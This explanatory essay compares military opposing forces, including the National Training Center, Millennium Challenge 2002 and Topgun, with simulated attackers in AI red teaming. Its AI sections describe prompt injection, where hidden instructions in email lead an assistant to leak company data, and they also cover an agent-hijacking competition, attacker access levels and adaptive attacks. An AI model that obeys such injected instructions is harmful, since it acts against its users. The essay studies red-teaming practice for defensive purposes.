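# How realistic are practice adversaries? Opposing forces in military training and simulated attackers in AI red teaming

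## What makes a practice opponent realistic?

A red team is a group of people, or sometimes a piece of software, that plays the attacker in order to train or test a defender. Armies keep whole units for the purpose, companies hire specialists to break into their offices and networks, and AI developers set human testers and other AI models to attack their own products. For US government computer security, NIST's glossary entry *red team* gives the official definition: a group with authority to imitate a potential adversary's attack capabilities against an organisation, so as to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

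*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, uses "red team" more loosely, to include devil's advocates and outside advisory boards as well as the "surrogate adversaries" who play an enemy. Realism is mainly a problem for surrogate adversaries, since a devil's advocate doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular.

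An opposing force, or OPFOR, is a military unit that plays the enemy in an exercise. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays this role at the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert. The site is a combat training centre, a large instrumented range where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. The visitors are the training audience, the people the exercise is meant to train. Lasers and sensors replace live ammunition. The U.S. Army wants its opposing forces to have modern armoured vehicles with night optics, attack aircraft, drones, air defences and electronic warfare equipment.

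In AI red teaming, for example, more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading AI models in a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. The models were working as agents, meaning they could use tools, write code or operate a computer for a user. The usual hijacking technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. NIST reports that the entrants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against every model.

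Practice opponents differ from the adversaries they represent, as when a cavalry regiment in California plays a foreign army or a contestant with permission to attack plays a thief. Whether a difference matters depends on what it is and what the exercise is for.

### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game of the early nineteenth century in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue. The National Security Agency (NSA) applied the practice to computing in the 1980s, using teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems.

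A 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver combined the military and computing kinds of practice opponent. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers trying to force a change in US policy. According to the Los Angeles Times article *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, about 30 specialists could use laptops from local shops and software from the internet, and could attack only unclassified government systems. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a study of the declassified records, reports that they still got far enough into Defense Department networks to degrade military command and control. The department set up its first joint cyber command in 1998.

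AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of it unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was at the time the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

The term "red teaming" spread to AI faster than the method did. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls emulating adversaries the defining feature of red teaming and finds AI teams weak at it. Cyber red teams model the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers, and agree on the scope and rules with the host organisation beforehand. In a review the paper cites, none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported such a preparatory stage.

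### Adversary fidelity

Adversary fidelity is how closely a simulated opponent matches the real one in the respects that affect the outcome. Other differences between the two do not lower fidelity.

How a practice opponent behaves can matter more than how it looks. Suppose a port wants its guards to practise against smugglers. One practice crew has a captured smuggling boat and the right clothes and radios, but the exercise schedule requires it to come up the main channel at two every morning, so the guards learn mostly to watch one channel at one hour. Another crew uses a borrowed fishing boat of the wrong size and colour. It has watched the patrols for a week, slips in at the change of shift, and turns back to try elsewhere if a searchlight comes on. This second crew gives the guards the problem that real smugglers would give them, even though an observer on the quay would call the first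 crew realistic.

How realistic an opponent is depends on the defence being tested and the purpose of the exercise. If the port relies on a radar that recognises the hulls smugglers use, the fishing boat is a poor test however cleverly its crew behaves, because the alarm depends on the hull.

Fidelity therefore has several dimensions, and an opponent can score well on one and badly on another.

| Dimension | What to compare with the real attacker |
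|---|---|
| Equipment or access | Vehicles, weapons and tools; for an AI system, how much of the model the attacker can see and which inputs the attacker controls |
| Knowledge of the defender | Plans, layouts, routines, details of the safeguards |
| Skill | Training, experience and inventiveness |
| Aims | What the attacker wants, and what the attacker would risk for it |
| Methods | Tactics, techniques and habits |
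| Freedom to adapt | Whether the opponent may change course when the defender reacts |
| Scale and persistence | Numbers, money, computing power, time, repeated attempts |
| Rules of the exercise | Safety limits, forbidden targets and fixed timings that a real attacker would ignore |

Designers can set some of these deliberately. The Defense Science Board called the level of access "a control variable" and gave examples from missile defence. One red team consisted entirely of British citizens, who had no direct contact with the programme and had to learn about the US system from unclassified American sources and from foreign ones. Another effort recruited about half a dozen young officers and civilians for each mission, all with recent engineering degrees and no special knowledge of missile defence. They designed countermeasures, and often built them, with commercial software and standard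 machine tools. That effort arose from a worry that the programme had neglected crude countermeasures, so a team of leading experts would have been less realistic.

For AI systems, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, and sees either the scores the model assigns to possible outputs or only the finished text. A customer of a commercial chatbot normally sees only the text. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access.

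Aims and methods are harder to copy than equipment. The Defense Science Board warned of red teams that fail to capture the adversary's culture and instead mirror their own side. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault to show how the right tools depend on the adversary. If the bank fears burglars, it can give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a confidence trickster who persuades an employee to open the vault, personnel files are more useful, and lockpicks might arouse suspicion and spoil the test. If the team fails to get in, the result is evidence only about the kind of thief it was equipped to play.

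The number of queries an attack needs is easy to overlook. Nasr and colleagues mention an automated attack, GCG, that runs for 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each step, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). That comes to 256,000 queries, roughly the total number of attempts in the Gray Swan competition. However skilled the attack, a real attacker might not be able to keep sending that many queries to a commercial service without attracting attention.

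The rules of an exercise can override every other factor in an opponent's realism. Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military experiment, was supposed to give the opposing commander some free play. The Defense Science Board concluded that the orchestration of events prevented this and made the exercise "more demonstration than experiment". But restrictions do not always spoil a result. The Eligible Receiver team used shop-bought equipment, and its chief targeting officer later said that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". The team won anyway, so its handicaps made the finding stronger. If it had lost, nobody could have told whether the defence or the handicaps were the reason.

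### Threat models, static attacks and adaptive attacks

A threat model is a written statement of who may attack, what they want, and what access, knowledge, skill and resources they have. It makes each dimension of fidelity an explicit choice. In one of CSET's examples, a company's AI assistant can read and send email and see private company data. The attackers know something about the system and want that data, so they send the assistant hidden instructions to find it and pass it on. The risk that the same assistant deletes company files by accident, with no attacker involved, would need a different threat model and a different test.

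*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's abilities more exactly. The attacker can write anything into the data that an AI agent retrieves, but cannot alter the user's request, the model's weights or the software that runs the agent. The attacker also knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

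In a static attack, the attacker plans everything in advance and does not adapt to the defence. The static attacker in He et al. writes the injection before the agent starts work and never queries the target. Many testing tools also use static attacks, sending a ready-made set of prompts. These sets are easy to run in bulk, but CSET points out that they may miss behaviour that emerges only over several turns of interaction.

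An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or revises it with knowledge of the defence. The attacker may study how the defence works, or may plant an injection, watch what the agent does, rewrite the text and try again. NIST concluded from its own agent hijacking experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, even when new systems already withstand the known attacks.

Testers usually report the results of either kind of attack as an attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets against which the attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. The two measures can give very different figures for the same system. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed against about 63 per cent of targets if given a hundred attempts at each.

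### Training and testing

Training is meant to change the defender, while a test only needs to measure accurately how the defender would fare against the real opponent. Good training produces transfer of training, the extent to which what people learn in practice improves their performance in the real task. Bad training can waste time or, worse, teach habits that do harm against the real opponent, which is called negative training.

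Training and testing can call for different opponents. Trainees may learn more if an instructor slows an attack down or repeats the part they got wrong. A tester who did the same would produce a score that overstates how well the defenders perform. An opponent that wins in the first five minutes may give an accurate measurement but leave trainees with little to practise.

He and colleagues used different attackers for training and testing. To train an AI agent against prompt injection, they built a simulated attacker and rewarded it for the variety of its strategies as well as for its success. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, and the defender learns little more from thousands of versions of it. To test whether any attacks could still succeed, they then ran six adaptive attacks that kept revising their injections against the trained agent. Each succeeded in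 fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

### Copy, composite and worst case

A designer also has to decide whom the opponent should resemble. The opponent can be a copy of one named enemy. Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist with the US Army's training command, describes a series of manuals on how Russian, North Korean, Chinese and Iranian ground forces would be likely to fight American ones. Dunn recommends them for exercises where success depends on knowing a specific opponent, such as a mission rehearsal. The equivalent in computer security is adversary emulation, a test that copies a real attacker's documented methods. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's library of plans for such tests includes full plans that each follow one named group, such as FIN6, from its first entry to the removal of stolen data.

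A composite draws on several enemies. Another series of Army manuals combines the best tactics that analysts found among state and non-state forces around the world into one opponent. Dunn's reason is that, historically, no single real force has had the equipment, organisation and tactics to challenge every task that an American brigade may have to carry out. But no brigade will ever meet this exact enemy. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense does something similar on a small scale with its "micro" plans, each of which reproduces a behaviour common to several groups.

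A worst case starts from what an attacker could do, whether or not any known attacker does it. Nasr and colleagues want developers to judge defences against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to the defence's design and has ample computing power. They take this convention from computer security, where it ensures that a result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limitations of the particular attacker. The US Navy's long-running programme to find weaknesses in its missile submarines has similarly worked from physical principles and technical feasibility, without considering a given adversary's culture or politics.

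A composite opponent can be hard to distinguish from a worst-case one. Dunn describes the Army's composite as the most dangerous adversary the United States could face in a tactical fight. But it contains only practices that analysts found in real forces, while a worst-case attacker may do something nobody has tried yet.

The choice between a worst-case attacker and an accurate copy of a particular enemy affects what a result can prove. A defence that withstood every worst-case attack would also withstand weaker attackers with the same access and aims, which is the method's main appeal. In practice, testers can run only the strongest attack anyone has found, so a defence that survives might still fail against a stronger one. If breaking the defence took full knowledge of it and a day on a cluster of processors, the test shows that the defence can fail, but not how likely a real break-in is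 this year. An accurate copy gives a better estimate of the risk from the enemy it imitates, but may reveal little about the risk from others.

A worst-case test covers only the attacks in its threat model. Testing a system against the strongest imaginable prompt injection doesn't show whether a thief could succeed by bribing an administrator. Sinha and colleagues observe that real attackers follow the path of least resistance, which may lie outside the threat model.

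## Why do armies train against opponents that differ from the real enemy?

An army has to use its own soldiers to play a foreign enemy in training. These soldiers differ from the real enemy because the army knows that enemy only in part, keeps some of what it knows secret, and has to train without killing anyone. The US Army creates its opponents in stages, starting with intelligence reports and ending with soldiers who have lasers on their rifles, and at each stage the opponent becomes less like the real enemy.

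### How the US Army builds an enemy

The intelligence staff of the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) begin by studying foreign armies and armed groups. According to the Army, they look for a force that is a plausible threat and also challenges American units on the tasks they have to practise. These aims can conflict. For example, an accurate copy of a foreign army with hardly any attack helicopters would give an American brigade's air defenders little to do.

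The analysts then write two series of manuals. The six volumes of the TC 7-100 series describe the composite enemy, with four on how the opposing force should fight and two for the people who design exercises and training. The ATP 7-100 series consists of four manuals, each on a single country. Both series are unclassified so that they can circulate widely, which means they leave out anything the Army knows only from secret sources. Its assessments of how Russia and China would attack an opponent's whole military system are in separate, classified plans. Manuals also go out of date. When Dunn described the two series in late 2020, many of the composite volumes were nearly ten years old, and the Army had yet to publish any of the four on real countries.

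Since then the Army has leaned towards training against named enemies. According to the U.S. Army, TRADOC intelligence chief Ian Sullivan described a move from a "capabilities focused" opponent to a threat-based one at a conference of opposing-force specialists. He recalled the Army's chief of staff telling him that soldiers needed to know the Chinese army as well as they once knew the Soviets. The specialists still saw gaps between their forces and what they had seen in Ukraine, and wanted better drones and electronic warfare equipment, and more anti-tank missiles for troops on foot. Such gaps are more noticeable in a force meant to represent Russia or China than in a composite, which has no real army to be compared with.

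A practice enemy also needs a country, and the Decisive Action Training Environment (DATE) supplies five fictional ones (Ariana, Atropia, Donovia, Gorgas and Limeria) on terrain borrowed from the Caucasus. Each has a written study of its politics, economy, society and armed forces, and an order of battle, which lists its units and their weapons. DATE also includes a mock social media network for trainees to search. *The Evolution of Australian Army Training Adversaries*, a history in the Australian Army's research journal, praises the scheme but notes that the Caucasus doesn't resemble the islands and coasts where Australians expect to operate. DATE also lacked some figures that a detailed simulation needs, such as how fast a column advances or how wide a front a unit attacks on. As a stopgap, the Australians planned to map the Caucasus setting onto their own training areas, keeping the hills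 and renaming the towns.

American soldiers then have to play the Arianans or Donovians. In 2013, about 2,700 of them faced a visiting brigade of about 4,000 at the National Training Center, according to *11th ACR testing 'Dagger' Soldiers for AFRICOM missions* (Army News Service, 2013). Some of their equipment stands in for the enemy's. *11th ACR Evolves the Operational Environment* (Jernegan, 2016) describes an Outlaw drone that represents an enemy aircraft of the same class as the US Army's Shadow. Troops can learn from such a stand-in how to hide from a drone of that size, but not how to recognise the sound or outline of the real one.

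Finally, the two sides need a way to decide who hit whom. The training centres use lasers and sensors, but leaves can block a laser beam without being able to stop a bullet, so a soldier may survive behind a bush that would not protect him in war. *Train to Outthink, Outmaneuver, and Outfight the Enemy* (Chang, 2022) describes an American-led exercise in the forests of Poland that dropped the lasers for this reason. Referees decided casualties instead, using written rules on what each weapon does to troops at a given distance and behind given cover. Referees can count a shot through a bush as a hit, but the result depends on what they see and how well they know the rules.

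### Why the differences last

Better equipment could close some of these gaps, but others come from training conditions. Safety rules limit what either side can fire or fly. White (2026), in *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing*, lists German airspace restrictions among the reasons why a brigade visiting the centre at Hohenfels in 2025 might launch only a few hundred drones in 14 days. Another was that units arrived without any drones they knew how to use. By October 2026, in the fifth year of the war in Ukraine, the general in charge reported almost 2,000 drones in the latest rotation, over 1,000 of them expendable.

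Secrecy and diplomacy both give armies reasons to invent enemies. The Australian Army wrote a manual on the Indonesian army in 1966, when its troops were in Borneo defending Malaysia, but classified it as confidential. An army can teach about a fictional country in an ordinary classroom, and share the material with allies, without declaring which of its neighbours it expects to fight. However, trainees then can't use or test what they know about the real neighbour.

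Training objectives shape the opponent. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which trains headquarters staffs in computer-assisted exercises, had no opposing force until 2012. Its working definition of an opposing force, which Colonel Teeuw quotes in an account of the branch he once led, is a "realistic, dynamic, and challenging" opponent that enables the commander "to meet the agreed training objectives". If the staff must practise coordinating an air campaign, the enemy must act in ways that require one. In the early years, Teeuw writes, most of the enemy's part was little more than a long entry in the exercise's list of scheduled events. Officers on loan from other branches played the enemy until the centre set up a permanent team in April 2017, and that team often triples in size with borrowed staff during exercises.

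A training enemy can become outdated when nobody has time to update it, as happened in Australia. Australian troops first deployed to Vietnam in 1962, but until July 1970 their general training enemy was a Soviet-style conventional army with some South-East Asian insurgents attached. A new manual then introduced an enemy that resembled the Viet Cong, but it lost much of its value when the troops came home two years later. In 1980 the Army invented Musoria, a country whose forces mixed Soviet and Chinese tactics, and used it in exercises for most of the next 37 years. The 1997 edition removed irregular fighters altogether. Australian troops then spent 1999 to 2014 on almost continuous operations, mainly stabilisation missions in the Asia-Pacific and coalition campaigns in the Middle East, where guerrillas and militias mattered much more than tank divisions.

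Staffing was much of the cause. A single author, with advice from one section of defence intelligence, updated the Musorians every five years or more by what *The Evolution of Australian Army Training Adversaries* calls a "cut and paste" process, while TRADOC has about 400 people working on DATE. The Australian Army considered joining DATE in 2015 but declined because of the money and personnel required. It changed its mind in 2016, after Britain and Canada had adopted DATE. The switch caused an unexpected problem because Australian officers had learned to plan with templates of how the enemy normally deploys, and DATE's enemies don't follow templates. The Army found that it would have to rewrite parts of its planning doctrine, which suggests how much training against the predictable Musorians had shaped the way its officers planned.

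### When the opposing force is too good

An opposing force can also be better than the real enemy. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment seldom lost a battle in the late 1990s, when Colonel John Rosenberger commanded it, although it used technology from the 1960s and 1970s against brigades with the Army's best equipment. Its soldiers came from the same Army, and about 40 per cent of them left every year.

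Rosenberger, in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, argues that the regiment's success came from more than fighting far more often than its visitors and knowing the ground in detail. The regiment lived and trained as one permanent team of tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers, while many visiting brigades were temporary collections of units from different bases. He compares them to a neighbourhood pick-up side facing the Denver Broncos. The regiment also tested every soldier and leader, with written and oral exams and practical demonstrations, before letting them fight. In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3*, he adds that the regiment habitually rehearsed. Within eight hours of an order, commanders were walking through two or three versions of the coming battle on a large model of the terrain.

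Even so, most of Rosenberger's own explanation involves repetition and familiar ground. He calls the frequency of training "absolutely critical", because people forget complex tasks and newcomers keep arriving. The regiment taught its members how to use terrain before anything else. One reader of the essay's online reprint commented that the Army later reorganised its brigades into permanent combined teams, much as Rosenberger wanted, and that the regiment still regularly beat them. If so, organisation was not its main advantage. Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'*, a report based on interviews with the regiment's current and former officers, names constant practice as the biggest secret of its success. One captain interviewed had spent seven years there and averaged eight to ten battles a year, or 56 to 70 in total.

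The regiment's officers have fought American brigades dozens of times over the same valleys, which no foreign army's officers have done. The regiment also runs a battle in a rather American way. Rosenberger describes units that carry on without orders because everyone knows the commander's intent, and a training programme that follows a US Army field manual "religiously". A visiting brigade that loses in the Mojave has therefore lost to an unusually experienced American unit playing an enemy. The defeat may show plenty about the brigade's weaknesses, but it can't show that the real enemy army would have won.

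The regiment's newest advantages are electronic. Its equipment ranges from backpack jammers to copies of high-powered Russian systems. Operators search for the frequencies that visitors use to control their drones and then watch the video feed. Inexperienced pilots leave their own coordinates visible on the feed, and a simulated strike follows. The regiment also uses generative AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices from recordings of speeches and ceremonies, and it gives false orders in those voices.

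None of this cuts a brigade off completely. Army doctrine calls for four layers of communication, and officers interviewed by Breaking Defense said that visiting units usually found one that worked. The harm comes from slower decisions, because commanders used to a live digital map have to manage with crackling radio or short text messages. Their units then attack one at a time, and the regiment can defeat them separately. These accounts come from the winning side, and from officers whose job is to find such faults. They also describe a force with many more jammers and drones than a typical American brigade, and fewer armoured vehicles, so it may be better for practising against electronic attack than against a large armoured assault.

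Militaries have other ways to find more demanding training opponents. Air forces keep aggressor squadrons, whose pilots play the enemy, and some recent exercises have brought in Ukrainian drone crews.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a practice enemy concerns Millennium Challenge, a 2002 experiment run by U.S. Joint Forces Command. The Defense Science Board complained that orchestration got in the way of free play. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a plan for winning quickly with superior information, fast communications and every kind of national pressure, from diplomacy to bombing. More than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, and live units operated alongside units simulated by a network of 42 linked computer models. The experiment cost about $250 million.

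In Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise set in 2007, the retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy forces in the south of a country called Red. He gave his account in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which he finished before the exercise ended. Nate Jones, a researcher, requested the report in 2013. The request went through five agencies and took eleven years, and the Pentagon then released only part of the text (National Security Archive, 2024).

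Van Riper knew that the American side, Blue, could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights. Blue gave Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. When Van Riper's offers to negotiate failed and a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf, he decided to strike first. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes missiles coming from shore launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. Nineteen ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper recalled as "five, maybe ten minutes".

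The controllers then cut the number of ships destroyed to four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, they worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on.

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, agreed that the fleet had sunk but blamed the models. He explained in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Pentagon briefing, that the live amphibious ships had to keep to approved training lanes near the coast. The software moved the simulated fleet there too, in full view of the enemy, although the real Navy would have stayed over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems, because these kept shooting at civilian traffic.

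These are serious faults, and they make the sinking poor evidence that a real carrier group would have gone down in ten minutes. Van Riper had acknowledged another fault, which prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from the air. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience recalculated the battle without any hits from air-launched missiles, which removed only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, from the list of losses. But the recalculation did not correct for the fleet being too close to shore or for its other defences being switched off.

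Another finding holds despite the faults in the models. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's design, said at the same briefing that the controllers had known the attack was coming and Blue's commander had sensed it, but Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". The staff were relying on operational net assessment, an intelligence method that was one of the main ideas under test, and Cash said it had "obviously" failed.

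The argument was about more than the ships. Van Riper's report lists many other actions that the controllers forbade or changed, and the reasons they gave.

| What Red wanted to do | What the controllers decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lay mines and attack ships during the 17 days before play began | Not allowed; Blue's forces arrived unopposed | Blue could not revise its orders during the gap |
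| Attack at night | No major Red attacks from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m.; from 29 July Blue could attack but Red could only respond | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock |
| Have terrorists shoot down a civilian aircraft carrying Blue's forces | Refused | The computer handling Blue's deployment had no memory to spare for changes |
| Keep its air defences in action against the landings | Ordered to switch radars on so that Blue could destroy them, then to switch off survivors | The simulation had to match the live landings |
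| Use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded | Refused twice | Out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would have needed a higher secrecy level |
| Defend four islands | Told to script a surrender on two | Blue could not gather enough force for all four |

Most of these reasons come from the exercise's staffing, computers, secrecy rules and timetable rather than from what a real enemy would or could do. Some of the help given to Blue may have hurt it. The ban on attacks before play began let Blue's ships reach the Gulf unharmed, and Van Riper attacked them there.

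From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. After that, Van Riper wrote, Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who could win. When Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander, the controllers supplied his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Newspapers reported that Van Riper had resigned. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, denied this in *DoD News Briefing 20/8* (2002) and said that Van Riper had stayed to the end. Zenko writes that Van Riper gave up command after six days but remained as an adviser.

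Kernan had promised before the exercise that it would be "free play" and that the enemy could win. In September he said he wished he hadn't used the phrase, but insisted that nobody had fixed the outcome in advance. But his command's final report, which Zenko quotes, says that controllers constrained the enemy "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward, and he held back the other two, including operational net assessment.

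### Scripting and free play

Pace and Kernan's argument for controlling an exercise applies well beyond Millennium Challenge. An exercise has thousands of people for only a few days, and it wastes their time if the enemy ends it early. Pace imagined himself as a private who is killed on the first day in the desert and then sits idle for the next 13. Reviving him lets the Army use him for those 13 days, so armies routinely revive destroyed units.

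Kernan barred Red from using sarin for a similar reason. Transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours. Kernan said that real commanders facing a contaminated landing zone would have waited or gone elsewhere, and the exercise allowed neither. If he had let Red use sarin, he would have lost the landing and learned little about how Blue would cope.

Control also makes results comparable. Pace distinguished an exercise, in which one mind works against another, from an experiment, in which researchers ideally change one thing at a time and observe the effect. If the enemy acts differently each time, nobody can tell whether a new communications system affected the result. Cash, who had earlier commanded the National Training Center, said that even there only the ordinary soldiers in the opposing force act freely, while their commander is part of a "condition set", arranged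 so that visiting units train against a known standard.

These arguments justify reviving units, fixing a timetable and ruling some weapons out, but not using a scripted result as evidence. The controllers had told Red to surrender two islands, so the fall of those islands could not show whether rapid decisive operations worked. Van Riper accepted that the exercise might have helped staffs to practise procedures, but objected to anyone calling it a successful test of the ideas. Refloating a fleet needn't ruin a test, provided the organisers keep the first result and report it. Kernan himself said he would prefer to try out such ideas mostly in simulation, where controllers can rewind a battle and run it again without keeping live troops waiting.

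Supporters of free play think that scripting also damages training, because soldiers no longer have to find and outguess an enemy. Chang makes this case from Rifle Focus, the 2021 exercise in Poland that did not use lasers. Three companies from a Washington National Guard task force took turns, so that two fought each other while the third supplied the referees. Each fighting team had about 200 soldiers and 40 vehicles, with artillery, engineers and some Polish, Romanian and Croatian units. Neither side knew where the other would be. Teams earned points for what they destroyed, such as 50 for a howitzer and one for a rifleman, and nobody graded them on whether they followed the approved planning steps. When one team got hold of the other's radio plan, the director let that team listen in for several hours.

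The companies changed how they fought from one round to the next. They put more effort into reconnaissance and came to rely mainly on ambushes on foot to destroy vehicles at close range. One team cut the time it needed to arm itself and leave base from almost four hours to 52 minutes in two days. The captain of the winning company called the training the most effective he had ever experienced. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Chang writes as an advocate from inside the task force, no comparable unit did scripted training alongside it, and teams might get faster at leaving base with repetition under any training system.

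The director also had to intervene at times in Rifle Focus. Teams in the forest sometimes circled each other or attacked empty positions, and the director then gave them intelligence or set a deadline to force a battle. Chang points out that real units lose track of their enemies in the same way, but a three-day round is too short to wait for the teams to make contact.

Each company faced an enemy that adapted, hid and badly wanted to win, but this enemy did not resemble a foreign army because it had American vehicles, American training and much the same habits as the company. It was probably closer to a real adversary in its freedom to adapt than anything Blue met after 29 July 2002, though its equipment and methods were less realistic than those of the Musorians.

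## Did pilots who practised against enemy-like aircraft fight better?

Rifle Focus could not show how its soldiers would have fared in a real war. Such evidence is rare because it requires two similar forces to fight the same enemy after only one of them has changed its training. The air war over North Vietnam came close to meeting these conditions. The US Navy and the US Air Force both flew the F-4 Phantom, a large two-seat jet, against the same Soviet-built MiG fighters. The bombing campaign stopped in 1968 and resumed in 1972. During the pause, only the Navy began sending crews to practise against aircraft that flew like MiGs. That makes the war a natural experiment, a comparison in which no researcher assigned people to groups.

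American fighter crews did badly in the first half of the Vietnam War. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) counts 118 MiGs shot down for 55 American losses from 1965 to 1968, a kill ratio of 2.1 to 1. In the last part of the Korean War, the Air Force's ratio had been almost 14 to 1. Against the MiG-21, the most advanced North Vietnamese fighter, American crews shot down 5 aircraft and lost 18 between August 1967 and February 1968.

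Air Force crews had had little practice at this kind of fight. Between 1954 and 1962, a standard six-month training period included more than 100 missions against ground targets and only six against other aircraft. An emphasis on safety had also cut the Air Force's annual aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965. To keep losses down, Tactical Air Command strictly limited manoeuvring in air-to-air practice and had crews practise only against aircraft like their own. F-4 crews therefore learned to fight a big aircraft that turned poorly and often trailed smoke, whereas the MiG-17 was small and turned very tightly.

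Researchers for a Pentagon study called Red Baron asked the crews what had gone wrong. They held over 400 interviews and reconstructed 78 engagements, according to *Lonely Skies* (Zumwalt, 2015), a thesis on fighter training by an F-15 pilot. The crews said that their practice opponents hadn't looked or acted like enemy aircraft, and that they hadn't learned to manoeuvre at low altitude, where most of the fights took place. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, an Air Force summary, adds that the crews who lost rarely saw the enemy aircraft or even knew that a fight had begun. The Red Baron study recommended practising against real enemy aircraft or "realistic substitutes".

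The Air Force put most of its effort into equipment, including a gun for the F-4 and better warning of approaching MiGs. It was under pressure to get pilots to the war and had no spare aircraft for a new course. The Navy had Captain Frank Ault and his team review everything from missile factories to cockpits. The resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) recommended, among other things, an advanced fighter school at Miramar in California. The school became known as Topgun, and its first class graduated in April 1969. Combat veterans taught the students, who fought aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance and then went back to teach their squadrons. More than 200 had done so by mid-1972.

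| Force and period | MiGs shot down | US aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both services, 1965–68 | 118 | 55 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Navy, October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Navy F-4 squadrons, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

Angevine concludes that training appears to have been the key difference. Air Force F-4 crews interviewed after the war also ranked the Navy's training first among the reasons for its success. Navy fliers back from a second tour said meeting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

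### What else differed between the services

The Navy's ratio of 12 to 1 is based on only two losses, and with four it would have been 6 to 1. Even so, luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the services. If crews from both services had been equally likely to win each encounter that ended in a loss, a split this favourable to the Navy would occur less than 1% of the time.

The counts are less reliable than they look. Angevine's Navy figure for 1972–73 covers only F-4 squadrons, while the Air Force figure has no such limit. Institute for Defense Analyses' *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), the first volume of Red Baron, reports that the "box scores" of the air war disagreed, partly because the people keeping them defined an engagement differently. Few crews had any recording of a fight, so the researchers relied mostly on the crews' memories. Counts still conflict.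 For example, Angevine gives 24 MiGs as the total for all American forces from July 1967 to March 1968, but credits the Air Force alone with 27 from October 1967 to March 1968.

The Navy's improvement also looks larger because of where the comparison starts. The Navy ordered Ault's review during a bad run, and bad runs tend to end whatever anyone does. By the end of July 1966, the Navy had shot down nine MiG-17s for three aircraft lost, a ratio of 3 to 1. Going from 3 to 12 is still a big improvement, but it is fourfold, compared with eightfold for going from 1.5 to 12.

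The Air Force's formations put it at a disadvantage throughout the war. Its fighters flew in fours, a Second World War formation in which the leader did most of the shooting and the less experienced wingmen struggled to keep up. Navy fighters flew in pairs, which made better use of each aircraft's weapons. This difference may help explain why the Air Force's kill ratio stayed at 2 to 1. It can't explain why the Navy improved, because the Navy was already flying in pairs in 1967 and 1968, when it was barely ahead of the MiGs.

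Tour policy is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Air Force sent crews home after a year or 100 missions, and nobody had to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one. In 1965 its average fighter pilot had over 500 hours in his type of aircraft. By June 1968 the pilots facing MiGs averaged 240. Navy crews flew 60 to 70 missions on each cruise and came back for several more. The Navy therefore probably had more veterans in 1972 even without Topgun, though its tour policy had been the same during its bad year.

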